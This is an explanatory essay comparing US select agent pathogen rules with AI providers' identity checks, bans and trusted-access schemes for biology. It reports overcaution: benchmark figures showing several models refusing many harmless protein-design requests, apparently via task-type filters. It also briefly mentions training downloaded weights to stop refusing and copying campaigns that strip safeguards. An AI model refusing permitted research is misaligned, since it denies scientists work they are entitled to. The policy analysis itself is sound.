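In July 2014, staff clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six sealed vials labelled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus. The room belonged to an FDA laboratory that was preparing to move, and the vials apparently dated from the 1950s. By international agreement, only two laboratories may keep smallpox virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and the other in Russia.

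CDC tested these vials, found smallpox DNA in all six and grew virus from two. There was no evidence that anyone had been exposed, and CDC destroyed the vials the following year. The six came from a collection of 327 vials, some labeled with names such as dengue and Q fever. When NIH searched its other laboratories, it found more forgotten material, including ricin and plague bacteria.

Nobody seems to have been trying to evade the rules. The vials had stayed in storage while Congress passed the 1996 and 2002 Acts and the government built a registration system. An inspector checking a freezer against its inventory will not find a box in another room that isn't on any inventory.

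A forgotten API key for an AI service is much less of a problem than a forgotten vial of pathogen, because the provider can list every key unused for a year and cancel them all in an afternoon. No agency can produce a similar list of old vials, and a freeze-dried virus may still be infectious after 60 years.

The number of unregistered stocks is unknown. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 from work with select agents in regulated laboratories. That is a good record, but it doesn't cover places like the warehouse in Reedley. Similarly, AI providers can count only the fraudulent accounts they catch, but they also hold records of the undetected ones and can search them again when they learn what to look for.

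### What neither gate controls

People who download a model's weights can run the model on their own or rented computers, where its developer cannot read their questions or ban them. They can also try to train the model to stop refusing requests.

Organisms that are not on the select agent list are the closest pathogen equivalent to downloadable AI models. The government can at least add an organism to the list and require every laboratory that holds it to register or give it up. A developer can stop offering a model for download, but it cannot recall the copies people already have.

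Copying campaigns can move abilities from controlled models to uncontrolled ones. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that publishing its weights would spread its abilities beyond any government's control. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published weights for some of their models. Anthropic has not shown that these campaigns copied any dangerous biological ability, and they mainly targeted other skills. But if Anthropic's argument is right, a fraudulent account used to ask about programming could still matter for biosecurity, because some of what it extracts might end up in a model that anyone can download.

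### Who can evade which regime

An outsider with no laboratory or scientific career would find the select agent rules much harder to get past than AI account checks, at least when trying to obtain a listed agent from a registered laboratory. The outsider would have to get a job there and pass an FBI check, or persuade someone to commit a crime. Opening an ordinary AI account takes a few minutes, and even a verified account may require only a genuine passport. Access to restricted biology models is closer to the pathogen standard, since customers usually need the backing of a real institution.

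The comparison reverses for someone who can get a pathogen outside a registered laboratory. They might inherit an old collection, isolate an organism from nature or work in a country with weaker rules. Select agent officials would probably never learn of them unless somebody noticed a smell, a hose or a box. An AI customer, by contrast, can use a provider's model only through the provider or a cloud company that sells it.

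Organisations that need to use a model heavily for months will find it hard to hide from an AI provider, because the volume that makes the effort worthwhile also makes them easier to detect. They may still get a great deal from the model before the provider stops them, as the Claude campaigns did. A person who needs only a few answers is almost invisible in the account data, and their main obstacle is that the model may refuse to answer.

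Trusted insiders can get around both regimes most easily. An approved scientist can misuse an agent without forging anything, and an approved AI customer can ask questions that fit a declared project.

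## What each regime costs legitimate users

Almost everyone either regime checks is honest, so most of the burden falls on honest people. For scientists who work with select agents, that burden is mainly time, paperwork and security equipment. Most AI users notice no burden, but a model may refuse a biologist's ordinary questions, and anyone can lose an account by mistake.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

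*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) tried to measure the damage to research by comparing scientific papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after the two laws. It looked at how many papers appeared, who wrote them and which institutions worked together. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control and excluded papers that the rules could not have affected, such as review articles.

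The numbers of papers and authors both grew, though they should have fallen if the laws had driven scientists away. New authors entered the field faster than before, and the work spread across more institutions instead of collecting in a few large ones. However, authors also left the field faster, which did not happen with the control. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015), a review of the rules, suggests that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

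The burden showed up as fewer papers per research dollar. The table gives the figures Morse reports and the cost per paper calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
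| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But papers on the control also became more expensive, which the select agent rules cannot explain. Dividing by the control's increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because the government began spending far more on biodefence at the same time. If funding for a field rises tenfold and the number of papers triples, papers per dollar fall by 70%, even without new rules. Some of the new money would go on buildings and equipment that produce no papers for years, and some would go to projects too weak to win a grant when money was scarce. *Klebsiella* was not a biodefence priority, so comparing it with anthrax does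 not remove this problem.

CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) notes that Dias and colleagues could not match the funding to particular papers. Morse adds that they did not consider what kind of research the scientists were doing. Testing a vaccine on monkeys in a high-containment laboratory costs much more than studying a gene, and universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse had some motive to doubt that the rules were expensive, since he worked at CDC, which enforces them, and helped design the original ones, but his objections are still good.

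Changes in international collaboration are also hard to attribute to the rules. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and less common for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is the work the select agent rules should affect least. Visas, export licences or general caution might explain the decline better.

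The study therefore gives good evidence that this research became less efficient, but weaker evidence about how much of the decline the rules caused. A better test would compare select agents that received a lot of new funding with others that received little, since the same rules applied to both.

### What researchers said about the rules

Interviews offer a little evidence about the cause, because scientists could say what was taking up their time. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that everyone she spoke to complained about paperwork. Some said their work took twice as long. Scientists had to record exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory, and money meant for research went on guards, cameras and walls.

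Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that getting clearance for the Army's highest-containment laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months to get into a laboratory one level lower, where they trained first. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The Army adds its own rules to the federal ones, so delays at universities may have been shorter.

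Morse cites a 2004 and 2005 survey in which over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had used research funds to pay for security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. Many feared that an accidental breach would damage their careers.

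These answers are compatible, since a scientist can think that anthrax needs strict controls and still resent counting every tube. But surveys of people who work with select agents miss anyone who stopped working with them. Morse reports that more than one well-known scientist publicly stopped when the laws came in, and that some laboratories may have destroyed their collections rather than register them.

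### Why 105 laboratories withdrew

According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 105 entities withdrew their registrations between 2015 and 2024, or about ten a year. Only two companies and a university withdrew in 2024, and all three said they no longer needed the agents.

A laboratory might no longer need an agent because its grant has ended, because the scientist who used the agent has retired, or because the rules made the work so expensive that the laboratory chose another project. A laboratory with good relations with its regulator would probably say "no longer needed" in all three cases, so that answer doesn't reliably show whether the rules were the cause.

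Withdrawing is also hard to reverse, because an entity that changes its mind must apply again from the beginning. A laboratory between grants may therefore keep its certificate, and keep paying to comply, in case the work resumes. The programme could learn more by asking each departing laboratory whether it would have stayed if compliance had cost half as much.

The number of people with access has also fallen by about a third, from 13,171 at the end of 2012, according to Morse, to 8,902 at the end of 2024. This may be good for security, but it could also mean that useful research is not happening, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

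### Biology questions that models refuse

An AI service may refuse to do the work even after it has accepted the customer, a problem that registered laboratories do not face. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers who are pursuing beneficial applications".

How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the task. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that applied the same task to different proteins. The first was an ordinary human protein, the second came from a more dangerous organism, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third was a toxin or came from an organism in the highest-risk group, which included select agents. Each model received every request five times. The models also received 15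 openly harmful requests, which any careful model should refuse.

The models refused 20% of the requests about ordinary human proteins overall, but this average conceals enormous differences.

| Model | Refused: ordinary human proteins | Refused: toxins and highest-risk organisms | Refused: openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
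| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Some of these refusals added no safety on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the riskiest group, so its successor could not improve on that, but the successor refused more than twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 refused requests about ordinary human proteins slightly more often than those about the middle group. Grok 4.20 refused all the openly harmful requests and very few harmless ones, so a provider can stop obvious misuse without turning away many legitimate biologists. However, a model that rarely refuses may also be failing to refuse harmful requests, as Mistral Large 3 does.

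Refusals depended on the task as well as the protein. The four Claude models refused about 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of harmless requests to design an enzyme. Almost all their refusals cited safety policy in much the same way, so Weidener and colleagues suggest that a filter was responding to the type of request rather than the details of each case.

The riskiest group also contained legitimate work. One request was for a protein that would bind tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards a treatment. The Claude models all refused every request in this group, so a laboratory with federal approval to hold that toxin would have got no help from them. Because the test used ordinary API access, it does not show what customers with trusted access would have received.

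Refusals do more damage when software uses a model to carry out a long task, because one refusal can stop the whole task. If a task has ten steps and the model refuses each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the task will finish 60% of the time. If the probability is 20%, it will finish 11% of the time.

Other tests are much more reassuring. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark includes 144 harmless scientific questions, some of them on sensitive subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam responded as expected to 97.2% of them, and the other models it tested did so for between 97.7% and 100%. Answering a question is different from designing a protein, which probably explains much of the gap between these results and the less reassuring ones. The benchmark also scores responses by what a general user should receive. It has a separate set of 149 requests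 about legitimate but exploitable research, and refusing those does not lower a model's score on the harmless questions.

Both sets of results come from organisations with something to gain. Beam's developer would like its model to look helpful, and Weidener and colleagues work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company focused on the use of AI in science. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since May. Models now probably answer most harmless biology questions, but they could still refuse many harmless design requests, depending on the provider.

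### Failed checks, lost accounts and stored faces

Identity checks also block some honest people. Anthropic and OpenAI both require a physical document, so someone whose passport has expired or whose only identification is on a phone may be unable to pass. Others have to repeat the process, because approval for one OpenAI product may not carry over to another.

Neither company has published the share of honest applicants who fail. The posts on OpenAI's forum and the reports from Russian passport holders are individual complaints, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate. But if a provider checked a million customers and wrongly failed even 1% of them, it would turn away 10,000 honest people. By comparison, the FBI identified 18 restricted persons in all of 2024.

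Country limits are harsher, because the customer can do nothing about them. A biologist in an unsupported country cannot gain access by correcting a mistake or sending a better photograph. Even Americans lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026, because Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreigners. A wrongly banned user loses whatever they were using the account for until someone reverses the ban. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of that year.

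Some people worry less about failing an identity check than about giving a contractor a copy of their passport and perhaps a picture of their face. They can change a stolen password but not their face. The worry is reasonable, since in 2025 hackers obtained about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor working for the chat service Discord.

In February 2026, security researchers reported finding a large amount of code belonging to Persona, the company that carries out Anthropic's identity checks, on a publicly accessible server. They said the code showed that Persona's software could compare faces with watchlists and search for unfavourable news about a person. Persona replied that the files were code for its website's interface, much of which reaches users' browsers anyway, and that no personal data had leaked.

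The company's reply addresses the most serious fear, since exposing code does not necessarily expose passports, but it leaves unclear how much checking customers should expect. Code shows what software can do, but a client may use only part of it. A provider should therefore state which checks it uses, how long the contractor keeps the images and who else can see them.

Scientists who want access to select agents also have to give biometric data, in their case fingerprints for the FBI. Governments don't necessarily keep such data safer than companies do. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management said hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. But the FBI checks a few thousand people a year, who know in advance that the job requires it, while an AI user may be asked for a selfie in the middle of an ordinary task.

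### One laboratory makes two applications

Suppose a university laboratory with 20 people wants to work with the anthrax bacterium, a Tier 1 agent. It already has suitable containment but needs better security. The same 20 people also want OpenAI's trusted access for biology. The duties in the table come from the two regimes' published rules. Entries marked "assumed" are guesses to show how the costs compare.

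| | Tier 1 registration | Trusted AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Form 1 and plans for security, safety and emergencies: 400 hours (assumed) | Evidence of identity, authority, purpose and controls: 30 hours (assumed) |
| Checks on people | FBI checks and suitability assessments for all 20 | Verified applicant, named overseer and a list of approved users |
| Premises | Inspection, three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm: $500,000 of building work (assumed) | Secure computer systems, with no visit |
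| Waiting time | 18 months (assumed) | 4 weeks (assumed) |
| Work each year | 2,150 hours (assumed) | 40 hours (assumed) |
| Renewal | Certificate and FBI checks every three years | Not stated for trusted access |

Waiting times are especially uncertain. Some applicants for registration have waited for years, though one that applied in 2024 got approval the same year. OpenAI's page on special access lists no review time.

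Most of the 2,150 hours would go on routine administration.

| Yearly duty for Tier 1 | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible official's work | Half of a full-time job | 900 |
| Inventory and entry records | One hour per person per week, for 46 weeks | 920 |
| Training, including the briefing on insider threats | 8 hours per person | 160 |
| Continuing suitability assessment | 4 hours per person | 80 |
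| Preparing for inspections | 105 hours each, one every 14 months | 90 |
| Total | | 2,150 |

That is about 108 hours per person, or nearly three working weeks a year. At $60 an hour, this staff time would cost $129,000 a year, excluding guards and repairs. The laboratory would also have to enrol everyone in an occupational health programme, screen visitors and their vehicles, and work out how quickly armed or other responders could arrive. Renewing 20 FBI checks every three years adds about seven a year, a small part of the burden.

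The AI paperwork would take two hours per person and cost $2,400 a year on the same basis. Registration could still be more burdensome even if these figures are badly wrong. For example, if registration took half as much work as assumed and trusted access took four times as much as assumed, registration would still take almost seven times as long.

However, refusals could easily waste more of the laboratory's time than the AI paperwork. If each person asked five sensitive questions a week, the model wrongly refused 10% of them, and each refusal wasted 15 minutes, the laboratory would lose 115 hours a year. OpenAI would then help this customer more by improving the model's answers than by shortening the form.

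The university would probably pay for the responsible official and the safety staff, and the scientists' time would come out of their grants. Either source could fund the building work, as the 2004–2005 survey suggests. Taxpayers fund the FBI and the inspectors, and often the grants. For AI access, OpenAI pays its own reviewers and the laboratory pays for staff time. If OpenAI accepted the laboratory into its free scheme for American universities, the reported limit of 30 seats would cover all 20 people for up to a year, after which the university might have to pay for the seats.

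### A student and a small company with no sponsor

The select agent rules would not affect a student in Brazil who wants to design an enzyme that breaks down plastic, because she does not need a listed organism. An AI provider's access rules might hinder her a good deal. OpenAI's free academic scheme is only for American universities, and her university may not have the service agreement that the special access programme requires.

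She is left with an ordinary account, and enzyme design was among the tasks the Claude models refused most often. She might switch to a model that refuses less. DeepSeek V3.2 refused none of the harmless requests in the test by Weidener and colleagues, but it also refused only one of 75 attempts to get openly harmful help. She could also run a downloadable model on a rented computer. Either choice might solve her problem, but the stricter provider would lose a customer whose harmless work it could have seen. A dangerous customer could do the same.

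A three-person company developing a rapid test for plague has more options. It has a registration number, so it can pass a business check, and it can apply for trusted access if it can show suitable controls. But it must produce much the same evidence as a large university. A 30-hour application would take ten hours per employee, compared with an hour and a half per person in the laboratory of 20. One of the three would also have to oversee the other two.

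Registration would be much harder for the company. Building and running its own secure laboratory might cost more than everything else it does, so it would probably pay a registered laboratory to test its product on live plague bacteria. This makes sense for a physical agent because one secure building can serve many customers. An AI provider could similarly let a university sponsor the company, but the university would need a reason to accept the risk.

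### Who bears the costs and how to reduce them

Institutional sponsorship, reusable credentials, and deadlines for decisions could each reduce different burdens on legitimate users without making either regime much weaker.

| Cost | Who bears it first | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated identity and records checks | The applicant and the checker | Reusable credentials |
| Writing policies and plans | The institution, or a small company's own staff | Sponsorship |
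| Waiting for approval | Students, staff on short contracts and their funders | Deadlines |
| Physical security | Universities and research grants | Sharing a registered laboratory |
| Refused biology questions | The researcher | Sponsorship, if it brings fuller answers |
| Wrongful bans | The user | Deadlines for appeals |
| Risk to biometric data | The person checked | Reusable credentials, if fewer companies hold copies |
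| Exclusion by country | The user | None of the three |

Sponsorship moves some of the work to the institution, but it should also reduce the total amount of work, because a university can write one policy on AI misuse for 50 laboratories and already knows who its employees are. Sponsorship does little for people outside institutions, and could leave them worse off if providers came to normally require a sponsor.

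Under select agent registration, a scientist can use the same FBI assessment at several laboratories. For AI services, a trusted body could check a person's passport and confirm this to each provider without sending the passport itself. That would save time and leave fewer copies to steal. But an error by the trusted body would do more harm, since a person it wrongly rejected might be refused by every provider.

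Deadlines matter most to people whose time is limited. A student with three years of funding who waits 18 months for a laboratory to open has lost half of it. The Federal Select Agent Program meets its deadline for most inspection reports but has none for new registrations. A strict limit could lead officials to reject difficult applications to meet it. Requiring an explanation and a new date whenever a decision is late would be better.

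AI providers should be able to meet deadlines more easily than select agent regulators, because they have no building to inspect and can grant part of a request. OpenAI could, for instance, give a university's scientists fuller answers on low-risk subjects while it reviews the rest of their application. A fast decision helps a banned customer more than a generous one that arrives after the project has ended.

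### Which regime is heavier

Select agent registration is far more burdensome for each person it covers. Under the assumptions for the 20-person laboratory, it takes about 108 hours per person a year, compared with two for trusted AI access, or about eight if wasteful refusals are included. Most AI users never face a check.

AI enforcement affects many more people than select agent registration. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, nearly five times the number of people approved to work with select agents, although some of the banned users may have had several accounts. If all 8,902 approved scientists spent 108 hours a year on compliance, which is too high for those outside Tier 1, they would spend a total of about 960,000 hours. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would lose about as much time if a new check took each of them three seconds a year.

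An average loss of three seconds would be misleading, because nearly everyone would lose no time and a few people would lose weeks of work. A provider that wants to limit the harm to honest users should therefore focus less on the average length of its check than on the people who fail it and whether they have another way to get access.
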